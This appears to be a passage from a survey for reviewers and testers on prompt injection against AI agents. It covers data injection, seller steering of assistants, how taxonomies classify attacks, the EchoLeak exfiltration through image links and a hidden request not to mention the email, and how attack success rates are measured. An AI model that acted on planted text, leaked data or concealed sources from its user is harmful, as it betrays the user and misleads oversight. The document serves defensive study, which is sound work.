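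The scoring rule is much less suited to detecting distortion. No score can be negative, so an instruction that helps with one part of a task and harms another still passes. For example, booking Quick Ride helps the user get a ride. The checking model might also score the $10 surcharge above zero, which is enough to pass, because it relates to the fare comparison the user requested. Each additional user request adds a score to the sum, which can only make the test easier to pass. The test also scores instructions, and a false sentence in a summary may not contain one.

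A broad request has a similar effect. When a user asks the agent to complete a to-do list, Jia and colleagues treat the items on it as legitimate tasks, so the test offers little protection against someone who can add a plausible item.

### Outsider text that passes for trusted data

An attack can also contain no instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) describes attacks in which the model mistakes an outsider's text for data that trusted software supplied. For example, an email's sender field is trusted because the mail service fills it in, while anyone can write anything in the body. In an agent data injection, the model mistakes part of the body for a separate message from a colleague.

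They define the attack by comparing it with the more familiar kind. Let $M$ be the model, $I$ its instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $A$ the attacker's text, which always arrives as part of $D_U$. In an instruction injection,

$M(I, D_T, D_U + A) \approx M(I + A, D_T, D_U)$

so the model behaves as if the attacker's text were one of its instructions. In a data injection,

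$M(I, D_T, D_U + A) \approx M(I, D_T + A, D_U)$

and the model behaves as if the text were trusted data. It continues with the user's task but works from false information.

Choi and colleagues demonstrated this on several products. Browser agents collecting product reviews could be led to press a purchase button as if it would show more reviews. Coding agents ran a stranger's command because they treated it as a project maintainer's advice, and they accepted a code change after reviewing a harmless version that didn't exist. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports about their products.

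Choi and colleagues tested six models from late 2025 by giving them records, including emails, calendar entries and web pages, and asking simple questions about them, such as who wrote the first comment. The answer contained the attacker's data in 31 to 43 percent of attacks on structured records and 33 to 100 percent of attacks on web pages, depending on the model.

They then tested a complete GPT-5.2 agent in AgentDojo's simulated email, banking, travel and office software, adding 108 data injections to the benchmark's 935 instruction injections. With no added defence, the data injections succeeded 49.1 percent of the time and the instruction injections 0.2 percent. The two sets are not equally difficult, because AgentDojo's attacks have been public since 2024 and developers have had time to train models against similar ones, whereas the data injections were new. The comparison is still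 good evidence that a model can learn to refuse planted commands and remain easy to mislead with planted data.

Choi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a program in which a model judges whether an agent's actions fit the user's request. They didn't test Task Shield, which is earlier. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 data injections. It referred the other 14 to a human but identified the false data as the reason in only one, so a reviewer would have started with the wrong explanation in the other 13. The program checks for departures from the user's task, and these agents were still doing what the user had asked.

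Most definitions of prompt injection miss such cases for a similar reason. Suppose a user asks how much they spent last month, and the agent adds up a transaction list that includes a payment invented by an outsider. The total is wrong, but the agent has followed only the user's instruction. Liu and colleagues require another task to replace the user's, and the July definition by Siu and colleagues requires the outside content to contain instructions. The March formula by Siu and colleagues counts any input that caused an action as an instruction, so it might cover the case, but only if the reviewer attributes the invented payment to the outsider and not to the bank. The definition by Zhang and colleagues covers it most easily, because it doesn't require an instruction and an outsider has no authority to decide what the user spent.

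Methods that look for the influence of commands have the same limitation. AttriGuard's rerun, for example, preserves the information from outside content, so the invented payment would remain and lead to the same result.

An agent can believe a false statement without any data injection. If a stranger emails that an invoice is overdue, the assistant has read the email correctly when it attributes the claim to the stranger, but has misread who wrote it when it attributes the claim to the finance department. A reviewer can check this by comparing the source the agent relied on with the author in the original record. The agent's explanation is poor evidence because it repeats the mistake. In Choi and colleagues' study, the coding agents asked for approval before they acted, but justified the request by citing maintainer advice that no maintainer had given.

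### Sellers who steer an assistant's suggestions

A recommendation can be distorted even if everything in it is true, as in the October 2026 study of sellers by Wang and colleagues. The assistants in the study are proactive, meaning that they make suggestions without being asked each time. The seller knows nothing about the user and can write only the text attached to its own product. The assistant has the user's private information, so it can supply personal reasons for choosing the product and offer to help with the next step, such as preparing a setup checklist. The seller therefore benefits from that information without receiving it.

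The experiment used 144 invented decisions in areas such as shopping, travel and software, each with three options. The seller's product was the strongest option in a third of them, roughly comparable to the others in another third, and weaker on quality and cost in the rest. Wang and colleagues ran every decision with neutral text from the seller and again with text that steered the assistant. They kept the product facts, the user's profile and the order of the options the same. They counted a purchase only if the simulated user explicitly chose the product.

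They repeated this in three test environments with six models playing the user. Steering increased acceptance of the product in all 18 combinations, so the average gains of 34 to 77 percentage points did not depend on any one environment or simulated user. Since the facts about the product were identical in both versions, its merits can't explain the increase.

The most persuasive suggestions were difficult to distinguish from good advice. When Wang and colleagues replayed proposals with parts changed, an accurate connection between the product and the user's needs mattered more than added detail. A well-reasoned recommendation is therefore not evidence that the assistant chose the product independently. In longer conversations, the seller's aim could also affect how the assistant responded to objections, even if the user never accepted the proposal. A session without a purchase may therefore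 still contain a successful manipulation.

An unprompted suggestion is harder to assess for distortion than an answer to a request. If a user asks for the cheapest ride, the reviewer can check the fares, but if an assistant suggests a new software subscription unprompted, the reviewer can judge it only against the user's general interests, which almost any useful product could serve. A more informative test is whether the assistant would have made the same suggestion if the seller had only described the product.

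### Mistakes that need no attacker

Task drift is a departure from the user's task that no outsider caused. The agent may pursue a side issue, apply an old request to a new task or misread a record. Siu and colleagues classify their frying pan example as task drift, but this is doubtful because a recipe had recommended the pan.

Wu and colleagues describe two failures in which nobody intended harm. In one, a user made a medical appointment through a health app, mentioned heart surgery, hypertension and asthma, and asked for the most advanced service available. The user then asked for a flight to Paris. The assistant booked first class, which the user had not requested, probably because of the earlier remark about service. It also passed the medical details to the travel app and described the asthma as severe, which the user had not said. The travel app's description invited the assistant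 to share personal information it already had, but Wu and colleagues attribute the result to vague wording.

In the other case, a user reported fatigue and persistent pain while two apps were installed, one for diagnosing symptoms and one for writing fiction. The fiction app's description included an instruction to treat every later query as a story prompt. The assistant tried to accommodate both apps and mixed a fantasy tale with possible medical causes. The fiction app's developer had claimed far too much authority, but nothing suggests they wanted to disrupt medical answers. A reviewer should record this as a conflict between instructions, not an attack.

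Models make errors without being attacked, often enough to matter in any investigation. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, the models answered 15 to 19 percent of the questions about structured records incorrectly without any attack. The GPT-5.2 agent with no added defence failed 13.5 percent of its ordinary tasks. One wrong total in a session that also contains a suspicious email is therefore weak evidence that the email caused the error.

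### Separating manipulation, error and persuasion

Repeated runs, which help to show whether outside text caused a leak, can also distinguish manipulation from error. The reviewer compares runs using the original outside text with runs using a neutral version that keeps the legitimate facts unchanged. If the agent picks the more expensive ride in nine of ten runs with the original app description but one of ten with the neutral version, the description is almost certainly the cause. If it picks the more expensive ride in two of ten runs with either version, the agent is probably just unreliable at comparing fares. For a suspected data injection, the neutral version has to leave out the false record itself, because removing only the commands would change nothing.

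This comparison can't distinguish manipulation from persuasion, since an honest advertisement may also change what the agent recommends. Here the reviewer has to read the text and ask what it tries to settle and whom it addresses:

| Evidence | Manipulation | Error or task drift | Ordinary persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs with neutral text | The distortion becomes rarer | The distortion is about as common | The recommendation may change |
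| What the outside text tries to settle | Something its author has no authority over, such as a rival's fare or the assistant's ranking | Nothing that explains the result | The merits of the author's own product |
| Whom the text addresses | Often the agent, or nobody openly if it passes for a trusted record | Not relevant | Buyers |
| What the user can see | Often only the agent's own advice or a true confirmation | Varies | A claim the agent attributes to the seller |

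The last row is less reliable than the others because an assistant may repeat a seller's honest claim without naming the source, which is poor reporting by the assistant, not an attack by the seller. Conversely, a product page that tells assistants to rank the product first is an attempt to manipulate them even if the product deserves first place. In that case the user may lose nothing, and the reviewer should record an attempt with no demonstrated distortion.

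A reviewer needs the original tool results and app descriptions for all of this. If the log of the ride booking had kept only the final message, it would have shown only that a user asked for a ride and got one for $57. If the originals are gone and the reviewer can't recreate them, the reviewer can conclude at most that the output was wrong, not what caused it.

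## Assigning a case to a category

After deciding that a session contains a manipulation attempt and what the attempt did, a reviewer usually has to label the case so that other people can find it, compare it and count it. Several published schemes offer labels, and they often disagree because they answer different questions. Suppose the email assistant forwards its user's contact list after reading a stranger's email. Six questions about this case have separate answers:

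| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| How did the text arrive? | In an email that the assistant retrieved |
| What did its author want? | The contact list |
| How does the text work on the model? | This depends on the wording, which might claim an authority that the stranger lacks |
| What harm followed? | Private data reached someone who was not entitled to it |
| How long does it last? | Until the application clears the context, or longer if the assistant saved the text to memory |
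| How did the author produce the text? | By hand, or with a program that searches for effective wording (the log rarely shows which) |

The answer to one question doesn't determine the answer to another. If the assistant had ignored the email, the stranger who wrote it would still have wanted the same thing, but no harm would have followed. The stranger could also have put the same words in a shared document.

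Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 schemes for classifying prompt injections and jailbreaks, published between 2022 and September 2026. Most sort attacks by something other than how the text works on the model, or mix several criteria in one list. A label is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scheme it came from.

### NIST sorts by what the attacker violates

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the March 2025 edition of a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. Its guidance is voluntary and is meant to give later standards and practice guides a common language. The taxonomy classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which it happens, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and what the attacker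 knows.

The index groups attacks on generative AI under five headings: availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain. Indirect prompt injection has one identifier, NISTAML.015, which appears under three of them. Planted text would violate availability if it made the email assistant stop working, integrity if it made the assistant falsify a summary, and privacy if it made the assistant forward a contact list. The identifier shows how the attack worked but not what it violated, so a reviewer should also record the heading.

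The index has a heading for indirect injection, but under privacy it also lists "leaking information from user interactions" and "compromising connected resources". A theft of mail through an assistant could plausibly go under any of the three.

The misuse heading lists prompt injection in general but not indirect prompt injection, so it has no obvious place for a web page whose hidden text leads an agent to produce forbidden content. A coder would probably file that case under integrity. Vassilev and colleagues also leave out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. This excludes the polite emails that led Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's agent to send unrequested replies.

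### MITRE ATLAS describes an attack as a series of steps

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways attackers target AI systems. Security teams use such catalogues to describe an intrusion step by step. Release 2026.07 of *ATLAS* (2026) has sixteen tactics, which are an attacker's reasons for taking a step, such as gaining initial access, avoiding detection or stealing data. Techniques, listed under the tactics, are the ways to carry out a step. One attack normally receives several codes.

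Prompt injection is technique AML.T0051. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* defines it as crafting malicious inputs that cause a language model to act in unintended ways, and notes that the effects can last throughout a session. The technique has three subtypes:

- **Direct (AML.T0051.000):** the attacker enters the text as a user of the model.
- **Indirect (AML.T0051.001):** the model takes in the text from another data source during its normal operation.
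- **Triggered (AML.T0051.002):** a user's action or an event in the victim's environment sets the injection off.

The subtypes overlap because Indirect describes how the text arrives and Triggered describes what activates it. A hostile email that waits in a mailbox until the user asks for a summary fits both. MITRE's *Triggered* says that these injections often target agents and that the text may already exist in the victim's environment, which is true of most attacks on an email assistant. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists Triggered, the newest subtype, among the additions for October 2025. An apparent fall in Indirect cases after that date could therefore be due only to coders using the new label.

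MITRE has a separate technique for planting the text, *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* (AML.T0093). An attacker puts text into the victim's systems through a channel that accepts outside input, such as email or shared documents, so that an AI will read it later. The text may stay there for a long time and affect several users and tools. The stranger's email would get this code when it arrives and AML.T0051 when the assistant reads it. Forwarding the contact list would be a further step under the exfiltration tactic. Coding each step takes more work than choosing one category, but it shows each point at which a defender could have intervened.

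### OWASP ranks risks in two lists

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has a Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August for developers, software architects and security teams, who use it to decide which risks to work on first.

Earlier editions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied on a vote among practitioners. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the new edition gives the vote three-quarters of the weight and incident data the other quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection ranks first, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone. OWASP says this is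 because security teams work hard against injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

This may be right, but the categories could also lower the count. They mix causes, weaknesses and consequences, and the forwarded contact list fits one of each. If a coder had to choose a single category for it, "sensitive information disclosure" would be as accurate as "prompt injection", but choosing it would leave the case out of the injection total.

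OWASP also announced a separate Top 10 for agents in December 2025. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), the older LLM list covers a model that is a component of an application, and the agent list covers a model that acts, using tools and memory that lasts between sessions. Many incidents are borderline cases, and OWASP advises people to read both lists. Sotiropoulos, one of the agent list's leaders, explains its ten entries, which have the prefix ASI, in the presentation *Agentic Security* (2026).

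The table applies the entries most relevant to indirect injection to the contact list case:

| Entry | What it covers | Does it fit the forwarded contact list? |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 Prompt Injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend | Yes, because of the stranger's email |
| LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure | Private data reaches an unauthorised channel | Yes, because a stranger received the list |
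| LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency | The agent has too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy | Yes, if it could send mail without approval |
| LLM10:2026 Improper Output Handling | Other software uses the model's output unsafely | Probably not |
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | Yes |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Yes, because it used the mail tool |
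| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content steers the agent's later behaviour | Only if the text affects later steps or sessions |

Five of the seven entries can fit one short session. This does little harm when the entries are used to set priorities, because each one points to a different fix. For example, someone who blames excessive agency will remove the sending tool, while someone who blames prompt injection will look at what the assistant reads. But when organisations count incidents by entry, two with identical incidents can publish different totals.

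The same identifier can also refer to different risks in different editions. LLM06 meant Excessive Agency in 2025 and means Unbounded Consumption in 2026, so an old report that mentions only "LLM06" now points readers to the wrong risk. Names can vary even within one document. Sotiropoulos's slides use both "Memory & Context Injection" and "Memory & Context Poisoning" for ASI06. A useful record gives the number, the name and the edition.

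### Accidents and jailbreaks

The schemes also differ on what counts as prompt injection. MITRE and NIST both describe it as the work of an adversary. But OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from the previous edition, includes unintentional injections, and the 2026 definition, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine, still covers input from both legitimate and malicious users.

The 2025 OWASP entry gives an example that it calls unintentional. A company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to expose applications written by AI. An applicant who hasn't noticed the instruction asks a language model to improve a résumé, and the model follows it. The applicant did not intend this, but the company wrote the instruction for AI systems to follow, and the applicant would not have wanted the model to follow it. The advertisement therefore contained a manipulation attempt, however good the company's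 reasons were. A reviewer who records "unintentional" should say whose intention it refers to.

Jailbreaks cause a larger discrepancy. OWASP's 2025 entry treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, and MITRE's technique covers users entering prompts to get harmful content. Damianakis and Psounis leave out attacks that are only jailbreaks. A total for "prompt injection" under OWASP's or MITRE's definition can therefore include many cases in which no outsider's text reached an agent. Anyone studying agents that read external content needs a separate count of the indirect cases.

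### PIAtlas sorts by how the text works on the model

PIAtlas, the taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis propose in their October 2026 survey, classifies injected text only by its construction, which covers everything about the text except what it asks for and how it reaches the model.

The classes come from holding the attacker's request fixed and asking what else in the text an attacker could change to make a model comply. In this account, a model decides six things before it acts on an instruction: what the text means, where it came from, how its priority compares with that of earlier instructions, what reasons there are to obey, whether the request fits the current situation or role, and what form the answer should take. This is a simplified description of behaviour, not a claim about the model's internal structure. Each class corresponds to one decision and to the part of the text that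 affects it.

To compare the classes with known attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They labelled 8,663 of these. Of the labelled texts, 4,663 are templates from thirteen benchmarks, which are standard test sets. The other 4,000 are a random sample from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adjust their attempts to its defences. The last two columns show how often each class appeared:

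| Class | What the text changes | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Manipulation (F1) | The instruction itself | 99% | 99% |
| Structural Spoofing (F2) | Where the text appears to come from | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation (F3) | How easily a check can read the text | 5% | 69% |
| Social Engineering (F4) | The reason to comply | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario Framing (F5) | The situation or role in which the model judges the request | 14% | 4% |
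| Output Coercion (F6) | The form of the response | 8% | 12% |

The columns add up to more than 100 percent because one text can belong to several classes. The typical benchmark template belongs to two, and only 38.3 percent of templates belong to a single class. A form that allows only one answer for "type of injection" would therefore lose information in most cases. The levels below the classes contain 34 techniques and 131 finer variants, which matter mainly to people who build tests.

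A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned the labels and quoted the words that supported each one. One of the two researchers then labelled 300 of the texts without seeing the model's answers. They measured agreement as

$\frac{2m}{2m + a + b}$

where $m$ is the number of labels that both assigned, $a$ the number that only the model assigned and $b$ the number that only the researcher assigned. The result was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques, where 1 would be perfect. The classes are evidently clear enough for a model to apply them as one of their inventors does. Whether two outsiders would agree as well is unknown, because only one person labelled the sample.

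Damianakis and Psounis also tried to fit the 1,488 categories of the 44 earlier schemes into their own. They matched 779 to at least one class and judged that the other 709 classified something else, such as the attacker's goal. No category needed a seventh class, but this supports their scheme less than it may appear to, because F1 takes any instruction that fits nowhere else. For the same reason, a reader learns almost nothing about a case from its assignment to F1, and the useful information comes from the other five classes.

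PIAtlas assumes that every injection contains an instruction, so cases without one are harder to classify. A false payment added to a transaction list, as in the data injections that Choi and colleagues studied, may imitate a trusted record and so resemble Structural Spoofing. But it contains no instruction, so a strict coder could leave it out of the scheme.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Damianakis and Psounis found that AgentDojo, InjecAgent, ASB and AgentDyn, four benchmarks that researchers often use to evaluate defences for agents, each cover only two to four of the six classes. None contains any Scenario Framing. Only two sources in the collection cover all six classes with injections rather than mainly jailbreaks, and these are small, with 154 and 20 templates. A good score on one of these benchmarks therefore shows resistance only to the classes it covers.

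Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks include extra examples of Obfuscation, Scenario Framing and Output Coercion. The competition data suggests that Obfuscation is the most pressing gap, since it was about thirteen times as common there as in the benchmarks. Output Coercion was slightly more common in the competition, but Scenario Framing was rarer. However, one competition about one kind of assistant can't show what attackers do elsewhere, and the sample combines attempts against several levels of defence.

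Software can't yet sort cases by how the injection was constructed just by grouping similar texts. Damianakis and Psounis converted the benchmark templates into numerical representations and clustered them automatically. Within one benchmark, pairs of templates built with the same techniques ended up in the same cluster 98 percent of the time. Across benchmarks, the figure was only 0.3 percent, compared with 15 percent for pairs chosen at random, because each benchmark has its own style of wording. An organisation that pools incidents from several sources should therefore expect automatic clusters to reflect where the incidents came from more than how the injections were constructed.

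How an injection is constructed also explains less about real incidents than about test sets. Damianakis and Psounis coded thirteen attacks disclosed between 2024 and 2026, using at most three classes for each. All thirteen involved F1, five involved Structural Spoofing, and each of the other classes appeared once or twice. Many of the attacks worked because of how the text reached the model or how an application displayed the answer, and PIAtlas deliberately excludes both factors.

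### How the text was produced, and by whom

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, the review from February 2026, sorts attacks by how attackers generate the text. Damianakis and Psounis observe that it puts most hand-written attacks under one heading, "manual template", while PIAtlas spreads them over six classes. The review separates hand-written text from text found by an automated search, but PIAtlas classifies both by their form and can give them identical labels.

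Classifying an injection by what its text looks like helps someone design a filter. Classifying it by how the text was produced helps them estimate how long the filter will last, because that depends on whether an attacker can rerun an automated search against it. After a real attack, however, the method of production is often a guess, because the finished text doesn't reliably show how it was produced.

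The attacker's position and knowledge are usually easier to establish, and NIST's taxonomy includes both. A stranger who can email anyone is in a different position from a supplier who can edit a shared folder, even if both plant the same words. Knowledge matters because fewer people can carry out an attack that requires the exact system prompt than one that requires only a rough idea of what the assistant does. Damianakis and Psounis assume an attacker who can't see inside the model and knows only what type of application it runs in.

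### EchoLeak on every axis

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works across a company's mail and documents. According to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the security firm Aim Security found it in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, then published the details in June, after Microsoft had dealt with it.

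Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes an attack in which a remote outsider with no login could extract data by sending one email. The attack got past several safeguards, including Microsoft's prompt injection classifier and a link filter. United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that the recipient didn't have to click on anything, open an attachment or even read the message. The attack sent the data out in the address of an image in Copilot's answer.

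Damianakis and Psounis assigned the construction classes below, and Sotiropoulos used a variant of the case to illustrate ASI01. The other codes come from applying the published definitions to the public accounts.

| Axis | Code for EchoLeak |
|---|---|
| Arrival | Indirect, by email. In ATLAS: AML.T0093, then AML.T0051.001 or AML.T0051.002 |
| Attacker's position | Remote outsider with no account |
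| Attacker's knowledge | Enough about Microsoft's safeguards to get past them |
| Aim | Theft of data that Copilot could reach. In NIST's index: NISTAML.015, under privacy |
| Construction | Instruction Manipulation (F1) and Social Engineering (F4) |
| Harm | Researchers showed that disclosure was possible |
| Persistence | The email could wait in the mailbox. The attack didn't depend on saved memory |
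| Production | Security researchers crafted it, probably by hand |
| OWASP risks | LLM01:2026, LLM02:2026, LLM10:2026 and ASI01 |

LLM10 belongs in the last row because, according to Invicti, the 2026 edition extended that entry to software that automatically fetches outside resources mentioned in a model's answer. EchoLeak used such automatic fetching to send the data out. A team that filed the case only under prompt injection might concentrate on the email and leave the image channel open.

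Aim Security used its own label, "LLM Scope Violation", for cases where someone manipulates a model into leaking information beyond its intended context. Unlike the codes above, this label directly names the boundary that the attack crossed, but it makes EchoLeak sound more novel than it was. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, calls the attack an extended variant of those already seen in a dozen products.

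### Where two careful coders could differ

MITRE's definitions allow the email to be classified as either Indirect, because it came from an outside source, or Triggered, because it had no effect until Copilot retrieved it. A coder's choice will depend on which feature they consider first, so an organisation has to make its own rule. The simplest is to record Indirect for anything an outsider wrote and note the trigger in a separate field.

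How to classify the construction is also debatable. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the email included a request that the assistant not mention it, with compliance given as the reason. They classify that reason as Social Engineering. But a request to leave something out also limits what the response may contain, so a coder could add Output Coercion. Their rules reserve that class for hard constraints, such as a forced format or a ban on refusing, and don't mention omissions. Whatever its class, the request matters to an investigator because it was meant to conceal the email, and a user who saw only the final answer might have had no reason to suspect the email.

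Persistence can refer to the text or to its effect on the agent. An email that stays in a mailbox for months is persistent in the sense of AML.T0093, because it could affect every later session that retrieves it. Deleting it and clearing the current context ends the danger, because the agent has saved nothing from it. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a leader of the work on ASI06, describes a case where the effect persists. Researchers at Cisco found that a routine developer workflow in Claude Code could turn into a lasting injection, which they named MemoryTrap. In such cases, deleting the original source is not enough. Separate fields for where the text is stored and whether the agent saved anything from it would remove the ambiguity.

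People classifying a case could also disagree about harm. SiliconANGLE writes that EchoLeak "could have allowed" attackers to extract data, which describes a weakness rather than a theft. A vulnerability database would record a disclosure risk, while an incident database might record no harm or leave the case out. ATLAS similarly marks its techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realised. These labels also work well for individual cases, and EchoLeak would be "demonstrated".

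Because these four disagreements are independent and each has two defensible answers, careful coders could record one well-documented attack in $2^4 = 16$ different ways.

Coders could disagree further if they rely on different accounts of EchoLeak. In Sotiropoulos's variant, the user asks Copilot to summarise a thread, and the agent sends earlier emails and attachments to an outsider. Willison's short summary describes data that leaves when someone clicks a link. The original attack used an image channel, which let it work without a click. The differences are not errors, since Sotiropoulos is illustrating a category and Willison a family of attacks. But someone who coded EchoLeak from either account would get the exit route wrong. A coder should work from the original disclosure or a detailed case study, and keep the passage that supports each code so others can check it.

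### Which axes to record

For incident response, the most urgent fields are the channel, the internal resources the agent could reach, what data left and by which route, and where copies of the text remain, because each leads to an action. The channel shows where to look for other copies, including in colleagues' mailboxes, since a planted text can affect several users. The exit route shows what to close, and responders have to delete any saved note before anyone restarts the agent. ATLAS codes help here because they keep the steps in order. The construction class and the attacker's method of writing can wait.

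Testers choose the channel and the aim of an attack themselves, so they most need to report the range of constructions they tried. Damianakis and Psounis suggest that every benchmark publish the share of its templates in each class. An overall score will hide the fact that a defence fails mostly against one class. Testers should also say whether the attacks were fixed in advance or adapted to the defence, because the competition shows how different the two sets can be.

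Statistics depend on everyone filling in a few fields the same way: whether the text was indirect, whether the case was an attempt or a success, what harm followed, and whether it was feasible, demonstrated or realised. A coder should be able to give one case several codes, but each case should count once in the total. Two people should code a sample independently and publish how often they agree, as Zhang and colleagues did for their benchmark. Coders must be able to answer "unknown", especially for the attacker's aim and method, or they will guess.

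For all three purposes, it is safer to store the answers to the separate questions (channel, aim, outcome and persistence) and derive the official codes from them, because the case can then be recoded whenever a scheme changes. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. This helps translate one category into another, but it can't supply facts missing from the record. If a record contains only "LLM01", a later reader can't tell whether the text came from a user or an email, or whether any data left the system.

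## Measuring how often manipulation succeeds

An attack success rate is the share of manipulation attempts that succeed. It depends as much on the test as on the model, though people often quote it as a property of the model. The testers decide what the agent is doing, what the attacker can see, how many tries the attacker gets and what counts as success. Changing any one of these can change the rate several-fold.

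### The parts of a test

A test of indirect injection needs a user task, a place where an outsider's text can appear, an unwanted outcome, and two judges, one for the task and one for the outcome. Suppose the user asks the email assistant which of today's messages are urgent. The outsider controls the body of one marketing email and wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the answer. The first judge compares the answer with the messages that were urgent. The second searches the log for a call that marked the deadline message as read.

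The testers run the agent with ordinary text in the marketing email and again with the attacker's text. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, calculate three rates from such runs:

$\text{benign utility} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Phi_u(\tau_i)$

$\text{utility under attack} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \Phi_u(\tau'_i)$

$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \Phi_{adv}(\tau'_i)$

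Here $\tau_i$ is one of $N$ runs without an attack, and $\tau'_i$ is one of $M$ runs with an attack. As before, $\Phi_u$ and $\Phi_{adv}$ record whether the user's task and the attacker's task succeeded. The two utility rates show when an agent resists attacks only by refusing to work.

The measured success rate also depends on how the test simulates the attacker. In a static test, the testers write the hostile text in advance and never revise it. In an iterative-adaptive test, as He and colleagues call it, a program plants a text, checks what the agent does, rewrites the text and tries again, sometimes hundreds of times for one task. Almost no static attacks succeeded against the models they had trained to resist injection, while adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded up to 10 percent of the time, depending on the model.

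An attacker can achieve a high success rate after finding only a few weaknesses. He et al. compared two programs that learn to write attacks by trial and error. While learning to attack the same small model, PISmith succeeded 68.75 percent of the time and RL-Hammer 33.39 percent. But training the model to resist PISmith's attacks gave it less protection than training it to resist RL-Hammer's. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded 47.5 percent of the time after training on PISmith's attacks, compared with 27.5 percent after training on RL-Hammer's. He et al. think this is partly because a program rewarded for success tends to reword one effective idea repeatedly, so thousands of successes may all come from a single weakness.

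### Three results to record separately

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, tested an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Flash with many combinations of safeguards. Three of their results show what a tester misses by recording only the attack success rate:

| Safeguards | User's task done, no attack | User's task done, under attack | Attacker's exact goal achieved | Exact goal or any state-changing call |
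|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 63.8% | 13.3% | 53.9% |
| Two | 77.5% | 75.0% | 0.4% | 47.9% |
| Four | 5.0% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The four safeguards have the lowest attack success rate, but with them in place the agent could complete only one task in twenty when nobody was attacking it. The low rate may therefore partly reflect the agent's inability to complete tasks.

The last column covers calls that can change something outside the agent, such as those that send a message, move money or edit a file. A judge that looks only for the attacker's exact goal can miss a partial success. If the agent sends the contact list to a misspelt version of the address the attacker specified, the judge records a failure even though the list has left the mailbox.

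But a state-changing call isn't necessarily harmful, because many users ask for one. Without safeguards, about 41 percent of attacked runs contained such a call but didn't achieve the attacker's exact goal, and many of those calls were probably part of the user's task. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the column as a separate observation. Someone has to compare each call with the user's request to find the unauthorised ones.

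The zero in the bottom row comes from 240 attacked runs. If those runs were independent, the result is still compatible with a true success rate as high as about 1.2 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. When Chen and colleagues wrote new attacks with the safeguards in mind, the success rate rose to 8.0 percent, both with the two safeguards and with the four.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

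A public competition produced a much larger set of attacks. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues reported the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026). The security company Gray Swan AI ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes, and offered $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants attacked 13 models from 2025, so the rates below don't describe current models.

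The organisers designed 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools such as a shop's or a clinic's software, in 15 it worked on program code, and in 8 it used a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard. Dziemian and colleagues calculated the success rates from 37 scenarios, leaving out the four used in a pilot round.

Each scenario began partway through a conversation, with a gap in outside material such as the text of an email or a product review. The participant filled the gap, and the agent then took its turn, which could include several tool calls. The unwanted action was always close to the agent's job, as with the deadline message above, but clearly against the user's interests. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants would not pick targets by reputation.

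Participants could try as many texts as they liked and see how the agent responded before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. After removing exact duplicates for the same model and scenario, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes.

Two judges were used to decide whether an attack succeeded. The tool judge is an ordinary program that compares the agent's tool calls, file changes or clicks with a stored pattern to check whether it carried out the targeted action. The prompt judge is a language model that reads the agent's last turn, but not its reasoning or the attacker's text, and scores it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria. Every score had to exceed 7 for the attack to pass. The organisers based this threshold on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data.

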